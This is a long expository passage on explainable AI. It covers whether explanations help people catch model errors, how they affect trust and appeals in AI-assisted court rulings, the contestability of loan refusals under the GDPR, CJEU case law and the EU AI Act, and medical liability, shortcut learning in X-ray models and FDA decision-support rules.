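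The explanations in the experiments above did little to make predictions easier to check. A clinician who sees a heatmap must still read the X-ray to know whether the patient has pneumonia. Bansal's participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could not save them much effort. The logic questions took around a minute, so there was more effort to save, but an argument for one answer does not show that the other three are wrong.

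People often have no answer to check a risk score against when they make a decision. A loan officer can check whether the late payments listed in the explanation happened and whether the model left out something important, such as a new job, but cannot confirm from the applicant's file that the chance of default is 30 per cent. An explanation of a risk score is therefore more likely to expose a wrong or missing fact than a bad calculation.

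Other aids may work better than explanations. In the apartment experiments, pointing out unusual cases helped people who could see the formula, and asking people to make their own estimate first seemed to help too. A hospital could try both without knowing how its model works.

### Trust in unfavourable court decisions

People can also act as a check on decisions about them, for example by appealing. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment on how explanations affect this, announced in November 2026 by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked (a process explanation), told another how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and gave a third no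 explanation.

Participants answered on seven-point scales. Their confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation, so even people who received explanations leaned slightly towards appealing.

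Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations show respect for people's need to understand decisions that affect them. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. This can reasonably be called a gain in legitimacy. Courts owe people respect whether or not it changes the result, and someone who accepts a correct ruling avoids the cost and delay of a hopeless appeal. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia similarly found that a hearing and interpretable decisions narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

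But the Dublin experiment gives no sign that explanations made people better at judging whether to appeal. A general explanation of how the AI works contains no information about whether it was right in a particular case, yet receiving one lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. Most of the effect therefore probably came from receiving any explanation at all, and a court could produce that effect as easily after a bad decision as after a good one.

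Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, 100 of them wrong, and people appeal 60 per cent of both the correct and the wrong ones (these figures are invented). If explanations lower both appeal rates to 45 per cent, the court hears 150 fewer appeals, but 15 more wrong decisions go unchallenged. If explanations instead helped people recognise mistakes, appeals against correct decisions might fall from 540 to 360 while appeals against wrong ones rose from 60 to 80. Trust could rise in both cases, but only the second would clearly improve the court's decisions.

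Whether a decision feels fair is also a weak guide to whether it was right. Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, ran an online experiment with 929 people. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether they thought an AI system was fair and trusted it.

Researchers could find out which situation a real court is in by giving explanations to randomly chosen litigants and asking independent judges to reconsider a sample of the cases, including those nobody appealed. They could then compare appeal rates for right and wrong decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted decisions in the British justice system affect the people whose cases they concern.

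### A trial for one task

A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help its own doctors could run a trial using past patients whose diagnoses it has since confirmed. This would avoid any risk to current patients. It would randomly assign doctors to four groups:

1. Doctors who receive no prediction.
2. Doctors who receive the model's prediction and its confidence.
3. Doctors who also receive the model's explanation.
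4. Doctors who also receive an explanation that belongs to a different patient with the same prediction.

The main results would be the shares of wrong and correct predictions that doctors reject. If real explanations help, doctors who receive them will reject more wrong predictions than doctors who have only the confidence figure, without rejecting many more correct ones. If mismatched explanations work just as well, the benefit does not come from the information the explanations give about the patient. The hospital should also record how long each decision takes and how accurate the model is on its own.

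Such a trial has to be large because most predictions are correct. Suppose the hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of wrong predictions that doctors reject. Using the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

wrong predictions. If the model is wrong about one patient in ten, that means about 3,840 patient records for each group, and more if each doctor tends to treat similar cases alike.

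Adding extra mistakes would make the trial smaller but less realistic. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that decision-makers respond less to predictions after seeing more errors, and that workload and the frequency of predictions also matter. Doctors who see a mistake in every second case may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The equipment can also affect the results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed scans on their own devices, and their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected.

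Experienced professionals may also rely on models less than online volunteers do. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. If doctors mostly ignore a model, explanations may improve decisions by persuading them to accept more of its correct predictions. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the model's mistakes would still need the separate figure for wrong predictions.

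## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

If the staff using a model miss a mistake, the person affected by it may have to point it out. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactual explanations to help people do this, and European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. But an explanation can be true and easy to understand without containing anything that would oblige a bank to reverse a refusal.

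### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

An applicant who is refused a loan can accept the decision and ask what to change before applying again, which is called recourse, or argue that the bank should have approved the application. Contestability is the ability to show that the refusal was wrong and have it reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, observe that researchers have worked out recourse in much more detail than contestability. In their account, good recourse changes the facts as well as the decision. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt gets the loan and also becomes more likely to repay it. A successful challenge changes only the decision, because the applicant would have repaid the loan anyway.

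A bank's refusal of a loan can be wrong in two ways. It is wrong about the person if that person would have repaid, and wrong given the person's data if the default rate among people with the same data is below the bank's threshold. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20 per cent, and 30 per cent of applicants with certain data would default. Refusing all of them is right given their data, though wrong about the 70 per cent who would have repaid. The bank accepted those mistakes when it chose the threshold. But if only 10 per cent of these applicants would default and the model estimates 30 per cent, the bank refuses people who should be accepted under its own rule.

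The bank should refuse when *p*(*x*) > 0.2, where *x* is the applicant's true data and *p*(*x*) is the true share of people with those data who default. It actually refuses when *p̂*(*x̃*) > 0.2, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the data on file. *p̂*(*x̃*) can differ from *p*(*x*) because the model is inaccurate or because the data on file are wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank only to its own standards, and leave aside whether the threshold is too strict or an input is unfair. They reason that most disputes never reach a court, and that a bank negotiating with a customer cannot easily reject a rule it adopted. Because they judge the bank only by its own standards, their account does not cover discrimination, one of the most common grounds for a challenge.

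### What a surprising explanation proves

One example used a decision tree trained on 800 German credit records, with another 200 held back for testing. Of the applicants the tree refused, the one closest to approval had asked to borrow 1,344, in the dataset's units. The tree would have approved a request for 1,382 with everything else the same. LIME gave the amount requested a weight of +0.0614, so asking for more counted in the applicant's favour. Most people would expect the opposite, and the applicant seems to have found a mistake in the model.

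If two nearly identical people should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but possibly not about this applicant. The mistake may be refusing the request for 1,344 or approving the one for 1,382. If the approval is the mistake, the bank could accept the criticism, correct the model and refuse both requests.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with an artificial model, adapted here to lending. The model's only input is a number from 0 to 100 that equals the applicant's percentage chance of repaying. The bank should approve anyone whose chance is at least 50 per cent. For inputs up to 50, the model's estimate is twice the input. Above 50, the estimate falls back towards zero.

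| Input | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 65 | 65% | 70% | Approve | Approve |

An applicant with an input of 20 could learn from a counterfactual explanation that 26 would have been enough. The error this exposes is the approval at 26. For an applicant with an input of 60, LIME would show that a higher input lowers the estimate, although a higher input raises the chance of repaying. The estimates there are wrong, but the decisions about everyone nearby are right. A surprising LIME weight therefore proves less than a surprising counterfactual, because it shows only that some estimate near the applicant's case is inaccurate, and only if LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough. Anchor rules are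 limited in the same way. When one conflicts with what a loan officer regards as a sufficient reason for approval, the conflict shows that the model decides some nearby case wrongly, but not which one.

Even this depends on the expectation being correct. A lender can have good reasons to treat two similar people differently, for instance if one is 18 and the other is 17 and too young to sign a loan contract.

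Such conflicts are less common than the German example suggests. The tree was correct in 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70 per cent, and the researchers chose the most striking applicant they could find. The argument still holds for better models. It also applies even when an explanation reveals a good deal about a model, whereas the informativeness theorems concern how little an explanation may reveal.

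### Three kinds of evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that applicants rely on other evidence, starting with disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, changing only choices it cannot strongly justify, such as the random seed. All are about equally accurate, but 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is right given the data, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants how the models split.

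This is weaker evidence against the refusal than it seems, because the 30 per cent applies to a model the bank has not yet picked. Once the bank has picked one of the 70, the refusal is wrong only if approval was the right decision. The calculation does not give the probability of that, and the majority for refusal may even support the bank. The split shows that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to review the application but not, on its own, a reason to approve it.

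An applicant has a stronger case when the input data are wrong. Suppose the file contains two late payments by someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves this, the bank can run the model again on the corrected file. In the invented scorecard described earlier, removing the late payments cut the estimated risk from 27 to 5 per cent. The bank could then defend its refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. To use this kind of evidence, applicants need to see the data on file. Freiesleben and colleagues also propose "what-if access", which would let applicants run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

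Finally, the applicant may have relevant facts that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Nobody can observe in advance whether a borrower will repay, so such facts are often an applicant's best evidence that a refusal is wrong. Similarly, a student whose essay software flags for cheating might have dated drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

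The proof works only if the threshold is 50 per cent, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose 100 applicants look alike and have a 15 per cent risk of default. A bank with a 20 per cent threshold approves them all and makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 with no risk and 50 with a 30 per cent risk. The bank refuses the second group and now makes 35 mistakes, because 35 of those people would have repaid. But a 20 per cent threshold implies that accepting a defaulter costs as much as refusing four people who would have repaid, so the total cost falls from 60 units to 35. If predictions are ideal, extra information can never raise this total cost.

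In a real review, the bank has no model of new evidence such as a job contract, so an employee must judge how much it lowers the risk. Applicants will also tend to submit only the facts that help them.

### Where counterfactuals can still help

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard. Information supports a challenge if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review. By that standard, an applicant who could have had the loan by asking for 38 more probably has grounds for a challenge, even though the same fact would not justify reversing the refusal.

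They grant that the right counterfactual can help someone prove discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was the subject of a lawsuit over software that used personality tests to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. For his case to succeed, it had to be true that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness explained the score and did not affect his work. If changing only an applicant's race turns a rejection into an interview, that fact alone may be enough to prove discrimination.

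Freiesleben and colleagues' objection has less force here because the applicant is complaining about what the decision depended on, not the estimate's accuracy. However, a model can discriminate through a substitute for race, such as a postcode. If race is not among the model's inputs, nobody can test for this discrimination by changing race in the record.

Huang and Grote also grant that a counterfactual can reveal a pattern that does not fit the person. In their example, software rates a vegan patient as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the patient learns that the rating would not be high without the vegan diet. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to cause too much iron. The patient can use the counterfactual to identify thalassaemia as the overlooked fact to raise, but only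 if they know about the link with iron.

Huang and Grote deny that one counterfactual is generally enough. Many can be true of the same decision, and a company can choose one that does not embarrass it. A counterfactual meant for recourse must involve things a person can change, while a challenge for discrimination usually concerns things they cannot, such as age or race. The relevant counterfactual may also involve several characteristics at once. An employer's software might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but select her for an interview if both were. Checking every combination of three characteristics takes seven tests, and checking every combination of six takes 63.

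They also say that counterfactuals are not an efficient way to find wrong data. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, the applicant will discover the error only if the explanation mentions that ratio. Showing applicants their records would be simpler and more reliable.

Huang and Grote's remedy resembles what-if access. People would put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote acknowledge that this would be expensive and don't say how much cost is tolerable. Both papers rely on principle and constructed examples, so neither shows that these tools would help people win more of the challenges they deserve to win.

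### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see their data and, for these decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

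The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these articles in two cases about credit scores. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

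The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that people would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain the score on the agency, which has the information to do so. It leaves room for dispute about lenders that treat a score as one consideration among several.

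The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

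An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also supply scores it had calculated by the same rule over a one-year period.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not use it to understand the decision. An organisation cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its model is too complicated. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, specifies that the person must be able to understand which data the organisation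 used and how.

The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, may give an applicant no ground for reversal. The suggestion is therefore hard to reconcile with the judges' view that the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions. The judges also confirmed the customer's separate right under Article 15 to see her data, which would give her a better chance of finding an error.

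The words "actually applied" seem to require explanations, including post hoc ones, to be faithful, so a lender that sends plausible reasons its model did not use would probably break the law. However, the ruling does not set a test for faithfulness or entitle the customer to everything on the expert's list.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court can also compare the explanation with the real calculation, if it has the expertise.

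Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly. They argue that the right to express a point of view covers submitting overlooked facts, and that "meaningful information" could include being able to test what-if scenarios and seeing where models disagree. This reading is reasonable, but neither CJEU ruling adopts it.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and that significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it can apply when a loan officer considers a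 score before refusing a loan. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers further rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

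Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the first postponed section. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. Until this is settled, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a safer legal basis, because the postponement does not affect it.

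### Whether the right works in practice

Legal experts have doubts about the explanations that standard methods produce. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR to imagine advising a bank that used a random forest to refuse loans. Each expert saw SHAP attributions for the whole model and two of three explanations of a single refusal: SHAP attributions, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews.

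The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. Each expert assessed two refusals, one of a customer who would have defaulted and one of a customer who would have repaid, and their answers differed little. With nine participants, the study can identify problems but not measure how common they are. Its design also assumed that the bank was honest, and no participant tried to overturn a refusal.

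A right to contest decisions can fail at several stages. In an invented example, a fifth of wrongly refused applicants ask for an explanation, half of those receive one they can use, half of those find the mistake, and the bank reverses 60 per cent of the refusals they then challenge. Only 3 per cent of the wrong refusals would end in a reversal (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). The Austrian customer's case shows how long one stage can take. A court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and its decision became final. The authority responsible for enforcing it then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had provided nothing more. She was still trying to enforce the court's decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

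Regulators could learn where challenges fail by collecting figures from lenders for each stage of a challenge. They would also need to know whether the reversals were justified, since a bank that gives in to everyone who complains will have a high reversal rate whether or not its refusals were mistaken. To find out, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and compare their repayment rate with that of successful challengers. If 75 per cent of the sample repay and 92 per cent of the challengers do, the challenges are probably identifying people the model misjudged. If both groups repay equally often, the lender may be rewarding persistence.

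Successful challengers might be more reliable borrowers than other refused applicants for reasons unrelated to the explanation. To measure the explanation's effect, the lender could randomly assign some refused applicants to receive a counterfactual, and others to receive a counterfactual plus their full data record and the ability to test how different inputs would change the decision. Independent reviewers would check a sample of files from both groups for errors, including files of people who never complained. If the second group corrected a larger share of the errors in their files, the extra material would have made the right to challenge more effective.

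## Accountability in medicine

A bank can reverse a mistaken refusal, but a hospital often can't undo the harm from a missed diagnosis. Patients usually ask for an explanation afterwards, through a complaint or a lawsuit, and may not know that a model was involved.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a neural network that reads chest X-rays. The network estimates a patient's chance of pneumonia at 3 per cent, and the doctor sends the patient home. The patient dies of pneumonia two days later, and nobody can explain how the network arrived at its estimate.

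### Who answers for a wrong prediction

The doctor owes the patient reasonable care, and using software doesn't transfer that duty to anyone else. The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it never checked the network on its own patients. The developer may be liable for a defective product or for misleading claims about accuracy. A health insurer has to account for its own predictions when it uses them to decide how much care to pay for.

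The doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame one of the others. The doctor relied on equipment the hospital chose, the hospital relied on the developer's figures, and the developer instructed doctors to use their own judgement.

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals replied that technology companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, asks the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to make oversight by clinicians central. These requests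 conflict, because relying on doctors to catch errors makes it easier to blame them for the errors they miss.

The FDA's paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. That could be a sensible way to divide responsibility too, since a doctor has less chance to check a device that places orders itself. But the FDA regulates the sale of devices, while state courts decide most negligence claims, so a change in FDA policy would not by itself protect a doctor from a lawsuit. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

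### Following or overriding a model

Few courts have ruled on injuries from diagnostic AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the injury. In England, under the 1957 case *Bolam*, care is reasonable if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted it. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, their opinion must also have a logical basis. American courts ask what a reasonable doctor would have done and give great weight to customary practice.

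None of these tests requires a doctor to know how a tool works. A doctor could defend relying on the X-ray network by showing that good studies had found it accurate for similar patients and that other doctors used it in the same way. The defence would be much weaker if the studies had left out patients like these, or if the doctor had ignored something the network could not take into account, such as a high fever.

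In a 2019 *JAMA* article, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the possible combinations. The table summarises their reasoning for cases in which the patient is harmed.

| Model's advice | What the doctor does | Doctor's risk of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Low |
| Standard care | Rejects it and gives an unusual treatment | High |
| Unusual treatment | Follows it | High |
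| Unusual treatment | Rejects it and gives standard care | Low |

In the last row, the law protects the doctor even if the model's advice would have saved the patient. Price and colleagues warned that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. But the standard can change. If trials support a model and most hospitals adopt it, ignoring its advice could become negligent.

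Jurors may not reason in the same way. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's decision in hypothetical cases where a patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. If the advice was to give an unusual treatment, rejecting it did not make the doctor seem more reasonable than accepting it. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury, so the results are only a rough guide to real verdicts.

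A doctor who overrides a model should record the medical reason at the time, because after a bad outcome the patient's lawyer can point to the model's warning. If the warning came without an explanation, the doctor can't show where the model's calculation went wrong, but can still list facts about the patient that were missing from the model's input.

Opacity makes it harder to prove what went wrong. In the invented case, the developer may hold most of the evidence about the network. An explanation of the 3 per cent might help the family, but so might the network's error rate on similar patients or its outputs for altered copies of the X-ray. A court could order the developer to provide the error rate and those outputs even if nobody can explain how the network reached the 3 per cent.

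### What a patient has to be told

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before treatment. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court required them to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, along with any reasonable alternatives. About half of US states apply a similar test, and most of the others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

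Informed consent rules mainly concern the treatment, not how the doctor came to recommend it. In *Informed Consent and Medical AI* (2020), Cohen concluded that under US law doctors are unlikely to be liable for failing to mention that a model helped them form a recommendation, though there are exceptions.

It is harder to justify not telling patients how reliable an estimate is. Suppose a woman is considering major surgery because the ovarian tumour model described earlier puts her chance of cancer at 20 per cent. She would probably want to know that experts disagree about the threshold for operating, and whether anyone has tested the model on women like her. Her doctor can tell her both without being able to explain the model's arithmetic.

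A model can also affect which options a patient hears about. In *McCulloch* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need to offer only the alternatives they judge reasonable, provided a responsible body of doctors would support that judgement. If a model's estimate leads a doctor to judge a treatment unreasonable, the patient may never learn that it was an option.

### How shortcuts in medical images came to light

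A hospital that relies on a developer's accuracy figures needs to know whether the model detects disease or something that happens to accompany it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1 per cent of the others.

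A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the researchers tested the first two places separately, its AUC was also well below 0.931, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The combined figure was high because the hospital an image came from strongly predicted whether it showed pneumonia. About 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore correctly orders about 73 per cent (0.91 × 0.80) of the pairs made up of one image with pneumonia and one without. About 25 per cent of the pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the contents of the X-ray.

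To check whether a network could use this clue, they trained one to recognise the source of an image. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They also built training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both places or about ten times as common at one. The imbalance raised accuracy on new images from the same places, but not on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut.

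The external test revealed the problem, and the further experiments identified its cause. Heatmaps later showed that the labels marking the left or right side of the body helped identify the hospital. But heatmaps would have been a poor way to discover the shortcut, because many other parts of the image also helped identify it.

Explanation methods played a larger part in the COVID-19 case. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in a journal in 2021) examined models that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Heatmaps and computer-altered images showed that the models relied partly on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. The models also did worse at new hospitals.

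DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test can miss a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work at the second hospital. For example, if both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, and those machines leave similar marks, a model that detects the marks will pass the test.

Some faults can be found without running the model, by checking where its data came from. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) points out that most published COVID-19 models it reviewed took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five. A model could separate those from images of adults with COVID-19 by recognising a child's chest.

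Later cases suggest that such problems are common. In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 and 0.63, although a knee contains no plausible direct evidence of either habit. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023) ran experiments on a public collection of images, then repeated the experiments on images from a second hospital, which had confirmed its diagnoses more rigorously. One network's score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop suggests that the results on the public images were too favourable, but it does not identify a shortcut.

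### The dispute over explanations in care

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung, for example, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to signs of infection there or to something irrelevant, such as the edge of the heart. Doctors have to interpret the heatmap themselves and may assume that the network relied on what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore oppose making explanations a condition of using a model, and recommend rigorous testing inside and outside the hospital where it was developed.

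They do accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model as a whole. DeGrave and colleagues used them this way, but went further and concluded that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such models in care. In 2023 DeGrave and another group of colleagues applied a similar approach to skin cancer classifiers. They altered skin images in ways that changed a classifier's output, and dermatologists described how the images differed. The classifiers used some features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment, and some that a classifier shouldn't use, such as the colour balance of the photograph.

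Such audits don't show that a heatmap helps a doctor with the next patient. The experiment with biased models and hospital clinicians, described earlier, found no clear benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a 2025 review, still describes imaging systems as having excellent interpretability because they can highlight diseased areas.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, agree that post hoc explanations are too incomplete to resolve a conflict between a doctor's judgment and a model's output. But they argue that hospitals should not choose a model on accuracy alone, because doctors may ignore a black box, and then its accuracy would not benefit patients.

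Suppose doctors alone are right for 80 per cent of patients. A black box is right for 90 per cent, but doctors adopt its answer in 40 per cent of cases. A readable model is right for 87 per cent, and doctors adopt its answer in 80 per cent of cases. If doctors follow each model equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is 84 per cent with the black box (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80) and 85.6 per cent with the readable model.

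These figures are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues do not measure how much more often doctors follow readable models. Good trial results might also persuade doctors to use a black box. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study in which citizen jurors were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Their argument gives good reason to measure patients' outcomes under both kinds of model, but it doesn't establish that hospitals should prefer the readable one.

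### When US law requires a reviewable basis

US law gives developers a reason to show doctors the basis for a model's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, interprets the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

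1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The guidance is not binding, but its examples show how the agency applies the conditions.

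| Software | Regulated as a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's records match published guidelines | No | A doctor can review the basis |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without showing the key variables | Yes | A doctor cannot review the basis |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Yes | It gives a specific output, and there is too little time to review it |
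| Measures a suspected nodule on a scan | Yes | It analyses an image |

The X-ray network in the invented case would count as a medical device even if a doctor could follow every step of its calculation, because it analyses images. A sepsis alert would also count as one, even if it came from a six-line scorecard.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Doctors should also receive relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. The agency expects this however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The mammogram software fails this condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, give details about its development and validation data, or identify the key variables behind its recommendations.

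Developers can still sell a model if doctors can't check the basis for its advice, but they have to meet the requirements for medical devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Developers of software that meets the other three conditions can therefore either give doctors enough information to check its advice or accept regulation by the FDA.

A developer might try to avoid this choice by attaching SHAP attributions to a black box and presenting them as the key variables. The FDA's recommendations for the fourth condition don't include a test of whether these attributions correctly describe the model. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but that would only show whether doctors can use the information. An unfaithful explanation could therefore help a product escape the scrutiny that might have revealed its faults.

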